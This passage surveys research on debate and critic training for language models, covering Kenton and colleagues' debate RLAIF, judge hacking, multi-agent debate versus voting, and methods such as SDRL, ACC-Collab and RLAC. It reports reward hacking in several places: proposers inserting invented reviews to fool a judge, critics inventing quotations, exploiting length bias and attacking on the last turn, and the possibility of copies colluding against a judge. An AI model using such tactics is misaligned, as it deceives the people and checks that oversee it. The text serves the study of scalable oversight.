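The number of optimiser steps can matter even more. In the voting workflow with separate adapters, the three proposers' common adapter took three optimiser steps on their outputs per training step. When Zeng and colleagues merged these into one, accuracy no longer collapsed after step 190 and reached 60.9% at step 470, compared with a previous best of 50.9%. This ten-point gain came with longer training, but it is more than twice the 4.4-point gap between the shared and separate adapters in the original runs.

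## Debate training with one model on both sides

Zeng and colleagues trained loops in which the proposer and the critic earned the same reward whenever the final answer was right. In debate, one role gains whatever reward the other loses.

### How an opponent can help a weak judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate training for questions that are too hard for a person to judge directly. Two players each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The proposal rests on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, players who lie tend to lose, and a model trained to win debates learns to tell the truth.

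One example is counting prime numbers. Suppose the first player states how many primes there are below 2²⁰, which is about a million. The judge can add numbers and test one number for primality, but can't do a million tests. The first player therefore has to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and the opponent says which. The first player then splits that half in the same way. After 20 splits, the two players disagree about a single number, and the judge tests it to find out who was lying.

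Few questions divide this neatly, and the argument assumes that both players always find their best move. The experiment in the 2018 paper was also simple. An honest player and a lying player took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge, a small neural network that saw nothing else of the image. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When the players chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the games. But a search program made the players' moves, and every revealed pixel was accurate, which can't be assumed of sentences in a debate.

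Irving and colleagues suggest using the same weights for both players in a debate, because a player much stronger than its opponent may tell lies the opponent can't refute. They also considered rewarding both players for being honest, but nobody can define honesty in advance, so the players could agree on a consistent lie and both collect the reward. Giving the players opposite rewards is meant to prevent this. But two honest players could lose the ability to expose lies, and lying would then be rewarded again.

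### Opposite rewards in one set of weights

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on reading questions with two possible answers. They assigned each debater an answer to defend, which was wrong half the time. The experiment could therefore show an effect on the judge, but not whether debate leads a model to choose better answers.

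In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, August 2026), the proposer chooses its own answer. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses another model's judgement as the reward. A model trained this way can raise its score by answering better or by reward hacking, which here means learning which wrong answers the judge accepts.

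A single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model plays both proposer and critic, with a different prompt for each role. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stay fixed. The problems are similar to those on the AIME. Kenton and colleagues know the answers but use them only to measure accuracy. The judge solves 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The trained model's accuracy starts slightly below that and soon exceeds it.

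The proposer reasons privately and then writes a visible solution. The critic reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a short critique. The judge reads both visible texts and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The proposer's reward r is the share of votes in its favor, and the critic gets 1 − r. If six votes go to the proposer, it gets 6/8 = 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Neither reward depends on the true answer, so a critic that convinces the judge that a right answer is wrong still gets full credit.

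These two rewards always add up to 1. If training simply maximised their sum, the shared weights would have nothing to learn, because no solution or critique can change the total. Each reward must therefore count only for the tokens of the role that earned it, with the opponent's text treated as fixed context:

update ∝ A(proposer) · ∇ log p(solution) + A(critic) · ∇ log p(critique)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the shared weights, and A is the advantage, which measures how much better the reward was than expected. The first term raises the probability of solutions that win votes, and the second raises the probability of critiques that take votes away.

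To divide the batch between the roles, the program picks one turn at random for each problem. It plays the debate once up to that turn, samples several alternatives there, and plays each one to the end. Only the alternatives contribute to the update. In this invented example, the program has picked the critic's turn and sampled four critiques of one solution:

| Critique | Votes for the proposer | Critic's reward | Difference from the average |
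|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.50 | +0.25 |

A method such as GRPO would make the fourth critique more likely and the first less likely. Kenton and colleagues use a proprietary algorithm and don't give its formula. About half the batch trains the proposer and half trains the critic. If the proposer also writes a rebuttal, only about a third of the batch trains its first solution.

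### A separate baseline for each role

The critiques in the table compete with one another, so their average is a fair estimate of what a critic could expect, but a single average over both roles would not be. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem when they trained one model to play both sides of noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1, and system prompts specify which player the model is.

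Suppose that the first player wins 70% of games and there are no draws. Its average reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the second player's is −0.4. An average over both is always exactly 0, however lopsided the game. The table shows the advantage that each player's moves get with a shared baseline and with separate ones:

| Outcome | Player | Shared baseline (0) | Separate baselines (0.4 and −0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
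| First player wins (70%) | first | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| | second | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Second player wins (30%) | first | −1.0 | −1.4 |
| | second | +1.0 | +1.4 |

With the shared baseline, training mostly reinforces whatever the first player wrote and discourages whatever the second player wrote, regardless of quality. These effects would cancel out over infinitely many games, but in a batch of ordinary size they add noise, and the noise from both roles affects the same weights. With separate baselines, each player's advantages average zero, and a win from the weaker position is reinforced more strongly.

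Liu and colleagues keep a running average b for each game G and role p, and update it after every game:

b(G, p) ← α · b(G, p) + (1 − α) · R(p)

A(G, p) = R(p) − b(G, p)

R is the role's reward, and α sets how slowly the average changes. If α = 0.9 and the old average is 0.30, a win (R = 1) raises the average to 0.37 and gives an advantage of 0.63. Two models trained separately would each have their own average, but when both roles share weights, the developer has to set up a separate average for each role.

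When Liu and colleagues left out the baselines, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none within 100 to 200 steps, and its average score on reasoning benchmarks fell from 44% to 40%. With a separate baseline for each role, its responses stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters and its score rose from 40% to 47%. Using no baseline is equivalent to using a single average over both roles in this game, because the two roles' rewards cancel.

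Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *One Model, All Roles*, where they trained one model to play every participant in a conversation. GRPO relies on the outputs it compares being independent attempts at the same task, which the turns of participants arguing with each other are not. So the researchers replaced GRPO's group average with a learned estimate of the expected reward.

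### What the critic added

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with training on the judge's votes alone and with training on the known answers. The table gives the highest accuracy on validation problems:

| Training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| judge's votes, no critic | 72.6% |
| judge's votes after a critique | 74.7% |
| known answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the first and last rows (2.1 of 4.7 points). The figures pool three runs without a critic and four with one, but there was only one run with known answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to one problem as independent.

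Without a critic, accuracy fell after its peak as training continued, but with one it stayed near its highest level. This matters more than the two-point difference, because on a task without known answers nobody could tell when to stop training. But debate also learned more slowly, since it used a quarter of the learning rate and only half the batch trained the solutions. Slower learning would itself delay reward hacking, so comparing the two methods at the same number of steps probably overstates debate's advantage.

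The judge's reliability followed a similar pattern. Kenton and colleagues measured it by the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FN are the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. If a judge accepts 72 of 80 right answers and 10 of 20 wrong ones, its MCC is 0.42. A judge that accepts all 100 answers is correct 80% of the time, but its MCC is 0 by convention. During training, the judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one.

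When the proposer had no opponent, it fooled the judge by adding reviews of its own work to its solutions, as if the judge or a critic had written them. About 90% of solutions contained such reviews by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's visible response shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

In one problem, nine letters arrive in numerical order during the day, each on top of the pile, and a secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters. The proposer assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, so it counted only the 2⁷ = 128 sets of the first seven letters that could remain. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive late in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, and adding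 these up over all the sets gives 704. The solution included an invented review in which the critic "can't find flaws", although that run had no critic, and the judge accepted the answer of 128.

In a sample debate that went better, the proposer claimed a minimum at a value that would require a certain cubic equation to have three positive roots. The critic, limited to 100 words, pointed out that the equation has only one real root at that value, so the minimum can't occur there. The judge rejected the answer.

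Kenton and colleagues played proposers and critics from different stages of training against each other and found that debate had not settled into the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared. The critic improved for roughly the first quarter of training and the proposer for the first 40%. After that, their margins over older opponents stopped growing.

### The reward outweighs the role prompt

One version of the prompt tells the critic to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. The critic often did so early in training. But it gets almost no reward for confirming a solution if the judge agrees, and by late in training it rarely confirmed one. Critics prompted to give the strongest evidence against the solution ended up behaving the same way.

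Kenton and colleagues also told the proposer to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. It obeyed at first, and once wrote in text the judge could read that it was "supposed to give a wrong answer". During training, it reached about the same peak accuracy as a proposer with the normal prompt. So a role prompt affects how the model behaves at the start of training, but a strong enough reward can override it. The same is presumably true of a role token, since its meaning also comes from training.

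### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than fifty words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. This judge was easier to fool. Its verdicts deteriorated quickly without a critic, more slowly with a critique, and more slowly still when the proposer could also give a rebuttal. Accuracy was lowest without a critic and highest with a rebuttal, which brought it close to the level that the normal judge reached with a critique alone. The rebuttal did not help the normal judge.

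The extra turn helped even though the arguments were poor. The critic invented quotations from the solution and claimed that the proposer had misread the question. The proposer replied in capital letters and accused the critic of misconduct. Kenton and colleagues observed that the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it had read a rebuttal. This may be because the judge can't copy a forceful claim as easily when another contradicts it.

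### Critics that exploit the judge

These results depend on a limit on the length of the critic's critiques. In preliminary runs without one, the critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favour longer text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post with the same title as the paper, add that the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them. At 150 words, the critic used more bold text and occasionally dominated, but the proposer's accuracy held. However, a critic limited to 150 words cannot fully explain some errors.

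The critic also has the advantage of going second, because it can choose its objection to fit the solution, while the proposer must write a solution that will survive any objection.

In *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) describe a critic that exploited its judge while the proposer's accuracy still improved. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in both roles on the harder problems of the MATH benchmark, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. They computed advantages separately for each role. In the longer of their two debate formats, the proposer answers the critique and the critic gives the final reply.

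After about 50 steps of training in this format, the judge began to reject many more correct answers. The critic had learned to use emotive language to call every solution incomplete or inadequate. It often agreed with the solution in its first turn, then attacked it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. The proposer's accuracy still kept rising, and ended between the accuracy from training on the judge alone and that from training on known answers. With the same Qwen3 model as a stronger judge, critics learned much the same behavior more slowly, and the methods' results were too close to rank. These results come from one random seed, and Wells and colleagues had put more work into the debate prompts than into those of the baseline without a critic.

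A little arithmetic suggests why a misled judge can still train a proposer. Let f be the judge's false rejection rate and g its false acceptance rate, both measured after it has read the critique. A right solution earns 1 − f on average and a wrong one earns g, so the proposer's incentive to be right is

1 − f − g

The numbers below are invented:

| Judge | f | g | Right solution earns | Wrong solution earns | Incentive |
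|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| fooled by the proposer | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| misled by the critic | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| overwhelmed by the critic | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The third judge rejects most right answers, but it rejects wrong ones more often, so the proposer still has a good reason to be right. This probably happened to Wells and colleagues. The fourth judge rejects nearly everything, so right and wrong solutions earn almost the same reward, as presumably happened when Kenton and colleagues set no word limit. The formula leaves out the possibility that the proposer also learns a style that wins votes whether or not the answer is right.

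Wells and colleagues suggest penalising the critic when the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They do not yet know whether these fixes will work or whether subtler tricks will replace the old ones.

A critic could mislead the judge because it can't find real errors, or because misleading is easier. To test which explanation was right, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the known answers. In one version, the critic had to say whether a solution was right. In the other, it had to convince the judge of the correct verdict, which meant defending right solutions as well as attacking wrong ones. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well, but learned to persuade the judge only slowly. The two rewards are on different scales, so the size of the difference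 means little, but the model could evidently learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones and had trouble using that ability to persuade the judge. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too unlikely to change its initial verdict.

### Does the critic need training?

Kenton and colleagues also tried critics that did not learn. The results were no better than with no critic, and were sometimes worse. The researchers take this as evidence that the two roles must train together. They describe the experiments as preliminary and give no figures.

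Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, found almost the opposite. They are part of a research group called Arcadia Alignment, and they imitated training by selection, without changing any weights. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and a smaller Qwen model gave the probability that the solution was right after reading each critique. To simulate a stronger proposer, they drew n solutions from the pool and kept the one that the judge scored highest. For a pool of N solutions, the one with rank k from the bottom is selected with probability

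(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no draw scores higher than the solution, and the second is the chance that every draw scores lower. With N = 50 and n = 10, the solution the judge scores highest has an 18% chance of selection, compared with 2% for a single draw. A stronger critic works the same way but keeps the critique that most lowers the judge's score.

On a set of programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, which is reward hacking without any training. With a single ordinary critique added, the same selection raised accuracy. Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference on these problems, or on the visual puzzles and formal proofs that were also tested. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy on the programming problems and the puzzles but lowered it on the proofs, where letting the proposer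 think for longer worked better than debate.

Selecting among 50 solutions from an unchanged model is a mild test of a fixed critic, because the model can only offer tricks it has already learned. A model in training can learn new ones that work against a critic and judge that stay the same. Liu and colleagues saw something similar in games. A model trained against an unchanging Gemini opponent went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, but its gains on reasoning benchmarks levelled off, while models trained by self-play kept improving. However, Gould and colleagues used only 28 questions in their main experiments, and their estimates are too noisy to rule out a small benefit from a better critic. Their critics also had no private reasoning, so they often raised false objections before finding a real one, which made the judge distrust them.

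A third experiment is also inconclusive. In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a proposer to decide whether to trust a critic. A helpful critic points out the error when the proposer's first solution is wrong, and a misleading critic invents one when it is right. The proposer isn't told which critic it faces. They trained the roles for two rounds, so the proposer met trained critics only in the second. On MATH-500, Llama 3.1 8B went from 49.4% to 49.0% after the first round and 51.7% after the second, which suggests that training the critics helped. Qwen2.5 1.5B went from 55.4% to 57.6% and then 56.1%, which suggests that it didn't.

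If an untrained critic is good enough, there is no need to train one set of weights on opposing rewards. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the two roles may interfere with each other, but neither they nor Liu's or Wells's group tested separate weights. Debate therefore still lacks a comparison of shared and separate weights like the one by Zeng and colleagues.

### Who earns what, and who decides

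SPOC and PAG reward the critic for being correct, whereas debate training rewards it for winning, which it can also do without being correct. The table shows the resulting differences.

| | SPOC and PAG | Debate of Kenton and colleagues | Game of Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critic earns a reward when | its verdict matches the known answer | the judge votes against the solution | the proposer corrects an error (helpful critic) or abandons a right answer (misleading critic) |
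| Who decides | an answer checker | a weaker model | an answer checker |
| What the critic knows | the problem and the solution | the problem and the visible solution, but not the private reasoning | the problem, the solution and whether it is right |

When the solution is right, a debate critic earns no reward unless the judge makes a mistake. This reward rule lets debate training work without known answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts, and accept that it may lie. They also note that the reward is informative only if both roles try to win. Two copies of a model that already had its own aims could instead collude against the judge.

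Irving and colleagues suggested giving each player access to the other's internal vectors, which should make deliberate lies easy to notice, though not always easy to refute. This would be simplest with shared weights, because both players would represent things in the same way. Kenton and colleagues instead hide even the proposer's written reasoning from the critic and the judge, so neither would see it if that reasoning described a trick.

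After training, the model gives only the proposer's first answer, without a critic, rebuttal or judge. Its answers may be better, but the reward has not trained it to assess them fairly, and its criticism would be a poor guide to whether an answer is right. Debate can also be held when the question is asked. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that this helps judges above a certain level of ability.

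## Debate and review between different models

Kenton and colleagues used debate to train a model, with a judge deciding who won. Another kind of debate takes place while a system is answering a question, usually without a judge. Its standard form comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. With three participants and two rounds of discussion, it runs as follows:

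- Each participant answers the question alone.
- The program shows each participant the others' answers, including the reasoning, and asks for an updated answer.
- The program does the same again with the updated answers.
- It takes a majority vote among the three final answers.

The debates in the 2023 paper were mainly between copies of one model. The copies give different answers only because the program samples their tokens at random. One copy may still make a mistake that another avoids, and it can then compare its solution with a correct one.

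### Debate against a vote

This debate uses nine answers, three from each participant. Asking the model the same question nine times and taking a majority vote takes less compute, because no copy has to read the others' answers. Huang and colleagues raised this objection in 2023, in the same paper as their self-correction tests, and found that debate did no better than voting with the same number of answers.

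Debate beats a vote only if it moves participants from wrong answers to right ones. Suppose three copies of a model are asked for 17 × 6, and two answer 112 while the third correctly answers 102. A vote returns 112, while debate returns 102 only if one of the wrong copies switches and the third keeps its answer despite reading two solutions that agree on 112.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect little from debate. It represents a participant's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. In an invented example, a participant has three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so it has a 60% chance of answering correctly. It then reads five answers, each with a 60% chance of being right, and adds one count for each. On average, it ends with six counts for the right answer and four for the wrong one, which leaves its chance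 of answering correctly at 60%.

One model of debate treats belief in the right answer as a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. Some debates move towards the right answer and others away from it, but the average doesn't change, so nearly all the benefit comes from the vote. If five independent participants are each right 60% of the time and there are two possible answers, the majority is right 68% of the time before any discussion. When Choi and colleagues followed real debates over several rounds, the average belief in the right answer barely changed.

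The model assumes that participants count answers without weighing the arguments. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, a different group from the one behind SPIRAL, add a term for what a participant works out by assessing the solutions it reads:

new counts = old counts + private critique + w · (answers read)

Here w is the weight given to other answers. Suppose in the example w is 1 and the critique adds two counts. If it divides them according to the participant's existing belief, 1.2 go to the right answer, whose probability stays at 60%. If 1.5 go to the right answer, the probability rises to 7.5/12 = 62.5%. Debate helps only if the participant is a competent critic.

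Even then, the gains shrink. Each round adds to the total count, so the next critique moves the belief less. Participants who read the same answers also become more alike, which weakens the final vote. In the bound that Liu and colleagues derive for its error rate, N participants with correlation ρ count as

N / [1 + (N − 1) · ρ]

independent ones. Five participants with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7.

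### SDRL: practice at reading other solutions

Liu and colleagues use this analysis to motivate a training method, self-debate reinforcement learning (SDRL). For each mathematics problem, one model writes eight solutions. The program drops the problem if all eight are right or all wrong. In the version that worked best, it then picks one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common. The same model reads both and writes four or eight separate final answers. Every answer from both stages receives a reward of +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.

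The program shows the two solutions in random order. The most common answer is usually right, so if its solution always appeared in the same position, the model could learn to pick that position regardless of the reasoning.

The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. Five copies answer, then hold one round of debate. The "vote" columns use only the five answers given before the debate.

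| Model | Ordinary RL, vote | Ordinary RL, after debate | SDRL, vote | SDRL, after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.8 | 33.6 | 34.1 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.8 | 52.9 | 54.2 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 54.2 | 53.6 | 56.7 | 61.6 |

After ordinary training, debate changes accuracy by less than a percentage point, although it uses ten answers and the vote uses five. This is close to the martingale prediction. After SDRL, debate adds 1.7 to 4.9 points, so a single model can learn to make better use of what it reads.

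It is less clear whether debate then beats a vote among the same number of answers. In another test, Liu and colleagues took votes among four answers on MATH-500 and 32 on the other benchmarks. With the 8-billion-parameter SDRL model, the vote scored 88.4% on MATH-500 and the ten-answer debate scored 88.2%. On AMC 2023, the vote scored 93.6% and the debate 88.0%, but the vote had more than three times as many answers. A fair comparison on either benchmark would use a vote among ten answers.

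SDRL also raised the accuracy of single answers, from 52.7% to 56.3% for the largest model. During training, it samples up to twice as many answers per problem as the baseline, which may explain part of the gain.

### How often different models make the same mistake

A model with different weights might catch errors that copies of one model share, depending on how much the models' errors differ. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

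| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more often if they came from the same company or were built on the same architecture. More accurate models also had more similar errors. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. In a regression, this rate rose by about 2 points if the models shared a company and by about 13.5 points if both were one standard deviation more accurate. On HuggingFace, a shared company and architecture together added about 14 points, more than the 5 points added by higher accuracy.

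Models from different companies can still make the same errors. One model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong.

Some of this overlap comes from faulty tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 MMLU-Pro benchmark questions that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. All 37 chose the same option on one question, and 36 did on six others. In some cases the models agreed because the test was flawed, so measured agreement on errors somewhat overstates how often models share real mistakes.

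Shared errors limit the accuracy of a vote among different models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote among them scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The paper attributes this to correlated errors, though weak models could also have lowered the vote's score. Nobody knows which model is best until the answers are marked.

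Debate between models of unequal ability has a similar problem. In the counting model of Choi and colleagues, one participant might be right 80% of the time and another 40%, each with five counts. If both read five answers that are right 60% of the time on average, the stronger falls to 70% and the weaker rises to 50%, so their average stays at 60%. Mixing models helps only if the participants assess what they read, or if their errors differ enough to improve the vote.

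There appears to be no published comparison of mixed-model and same-model debate that uses equally accurate participants and the same number of tokens. Much of the case for mixing models therefore rests on measured differences in their errors and on arithmetic like the following.

### What a different critic can filter out

As an invented example, suppose a proposer answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. Its critic passes 95% of the 80 right answers, which is 76.

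| Critic | Wrong answers passed | Answers accepted | Wrong among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20 | 100 | 20.0% |
| same model, passes 60% of its own errors | 12 | 88 | 13.6% |
| different model, passes 30% of them | 6 | 82 | 7.3% |

Changing the critic nearly halves the share of wrong answers among those accepted, without improving the proposer.

A rate like 30% could arise if the different model solves each problem again and passes the proposer's answer when the two agree. Suppose the different model is also wrong on half of the questions that the proposer gets wrong, and that when both are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time, as the average pair did on Helm. The false acceptance rate is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. If the proposer instead solves the problems again itself, it might be wrong on 80% of the questions it first got wrong and repeat its answer in 75% of those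 cases, which gives 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%.

The agreement rates of Kim and colleagues supply only one of the two factors. The other is how often the critic fails on the questions the proposer fails. Two wrong solutions to a mathematics problem may also agree less often than two wrong multiple-choice answers, because open-ended answers can differ in far more ways than four options allow.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

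*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested one model as both proposer and critic, with a weaker model as judge. The proposer writes its own solution, and the critic reads it and decides whether to agree, so neither has to defend a position it did not choose. Both then argue for their positions, and the judge assesses whether the solution is correct.

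The baseline is consultancy, where the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for recognising right and wrong answers. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had worked through the solution itself.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked for itself: consultancy → debate |
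|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | programming | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B | gpt-oss 20B | programming | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | programming | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the other two results are not. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the largest Qwen model fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, because that prompt improved the judge's performance without a critic.

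The two groups differ in whether the critic tells correct solutions from incorrect ones better than the judge does when the judge sees only the solution. In the last two rows, critic and judge were about equally good at this. All five critics, including those two, were better at checking solutions than at solving the problems, so that advantage alone doesn't help a judge.

Judges in the last two rows also checked less after a critic had given its verdict. They summarised the verdict as if it were evidence, whereas the other judges treated it as a claim to check. In each of the five pairings, either both conditions held or neither did, so the results can't show which condition matters more.

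With the first three pairings, debate cut the judge's false acceptance rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points compared with consultancy. The critic's effect depended on the judge. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers was 35 points lower after it read the critic's first message than when it saw only the solution. Claude Opus 4.5 had been rejecting too many right answers as a judge, and adding the critic raised its acceptance rate by 33.3 points for right answers and 8.5 points for wrong ones.

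Elasky and colleagues then replaced the 35-billion-parameter judge with the 122-billion-parameter model that was already proposing and criticising:

| Judge | Solution only | Solution and critic's first message |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 66.1 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3.5 122B (same model in all roles) | 80.1 | 84.7 |

The same model still gained 4.6 points from reading its own critique, while the weaker judge gained 18.5 and caught up with it. In the three successful pairings, judges that saw the critic's output scored within three points of the critic, so the critic's ability roughly determines how well the judge can do. Someone who trusts the critic could use its verdict directly, and the judge is for cases where people don't want to rely on the stronger model's verdict.

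Arguments after the critic's opening rarely changed the verdict. Judges who read the whole debate agreed with those who read only the opening in 94% to 99% of cases. On programming, the researchers also had the judge read two independent proposers, each defending its own solution, to test whether extra text of any kind would help. The larger Qwen pairing's score rose from 69.5 to 71.7, which could be chance, and the smaller one's fell from 69.4 to 63.8.

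### ACC-Collab: an actor and a critic with separate weights

SDRL trains one model to read other solutions and answer again. *ACC-Collab* (Estornell, Ton and colleagues, 2025) instead trains two models, an actor and a critic, from the same starting weights. The actor answers, then revises after the critic comments, for five rounds of answers in all, and only its last answer counts.

At each turn in the training data, the program collects an ordinary reply and two guided ones, one prompted to aim for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. It then simulates another round several times from each reply and records how often the actor ends up with the right answer. For example, the actor might be right 40% of the time after the critic's ordinary reply and 80% of the time after the reply guided towards the right answer. If this gap exceeds a set threshold, DPO trains the critic to prefer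 the guided reply. A reply guided towards a wrong answer can serve as the rejected reply in a pair.

The critic learns first, then the actor learns to respond to it. As with SPOC's verifications, some training targets come from a model that was given the answer.

The table shows accuracy averaged over five question-answering benchmarks. The debate column gives results for four untrained copies, and DebateGPT fine-tunes a single model on answers produced by debates.

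| Starting model | Untrained debate | DebateGPT | Only actor trained | Only critic trained | Both trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1 | 76.6 | 78.7 | 76.9 | 79.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.0 | 72.0 | 73.8 | 74.1 | 75.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 70.6 | 73.0 | 72.8 | 71.6 | 72.7 |

Training only the critic helped all three models, but for two of them, training only the actor worked about as well as training both. The smallest model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, fell from 57.8% in untrained debate to 51.0% after training.

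Estornell and colleagues found that untrained critics were too agreeable, while trained ones disagreed more readily and gave more detail. They trained and tested on the same kinds of question, so a team might do worse on new subjects. The roles had separate weights in every team in their main comparison, so the gains show that training a critic helps, but not whether the critic needs its own weights.

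Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, use separate adapters and try to reward a critic specifically for fixing other participants' mistakes. Three generators answer, and three critics read the answers and write their own. Leaving aside a small bonus for short answers, a critic's advantage is

A = 2 · (1 if the critic is right, 0 if it is wrong) − 2 · (share of generators that were right)

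The critic earns +1.33 for a right answer if one of three generators was right, and nothing if all three were. The amount subtracted for the generators' results depends only on the text that the critic reads. In a plain policy gradient, subtracting such a quantity changes the noise in the updates but not their average direction. The rule may therefore work more by changing how strongly each problem affects training than by redefining the critic's job. Accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 39.9% to 41.9%. Two fully trained models of the same size, which had learned from more data, scored 43.1% and 44.3%.

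### RLAC: objections that an outside check confirms

In debate training, the critic can win by misleading the judge. *RLAC* (2025) prevents this by using an external validator to check the critic's claim. The critic names one specific fault, such as a false statement in a biography or an input on which a program fails. The critic earns 1 if the fault is real, the generator earns 1 if it isn't, and the other earns 0.

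The method suits tasks where an answer has to meet many requirements at once. Let R be 1 if answer a meets requirement c and 0 if it doesn't. The generator should maximise the expected value of

min over c of R(a, c)

which is 1 only if the answer meets every requirement. Checking them all is expensive for a biography and impossible for a program with unlimited possible inputs. The critic's job is to find the one most likely to fail, so the validator has to check only that.

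In the biography experiments, both roles started from the same Qwen3 model and then trained separately. The results below are for eight-sentence biographies by the 8-billion-parameter version, with 50 people in the test set:

| Training | Share of facts correct | Validator calls |
|---|---|---|
| none | 65.3% | – |
| checking every fact | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 88.9% | 76,800 |

On programming tasks, RLAC raised the average score of an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder model from 55.1 to 56.6. Training against the dataset's full set of tests reached 55.9 with about 40 times as many test runs.

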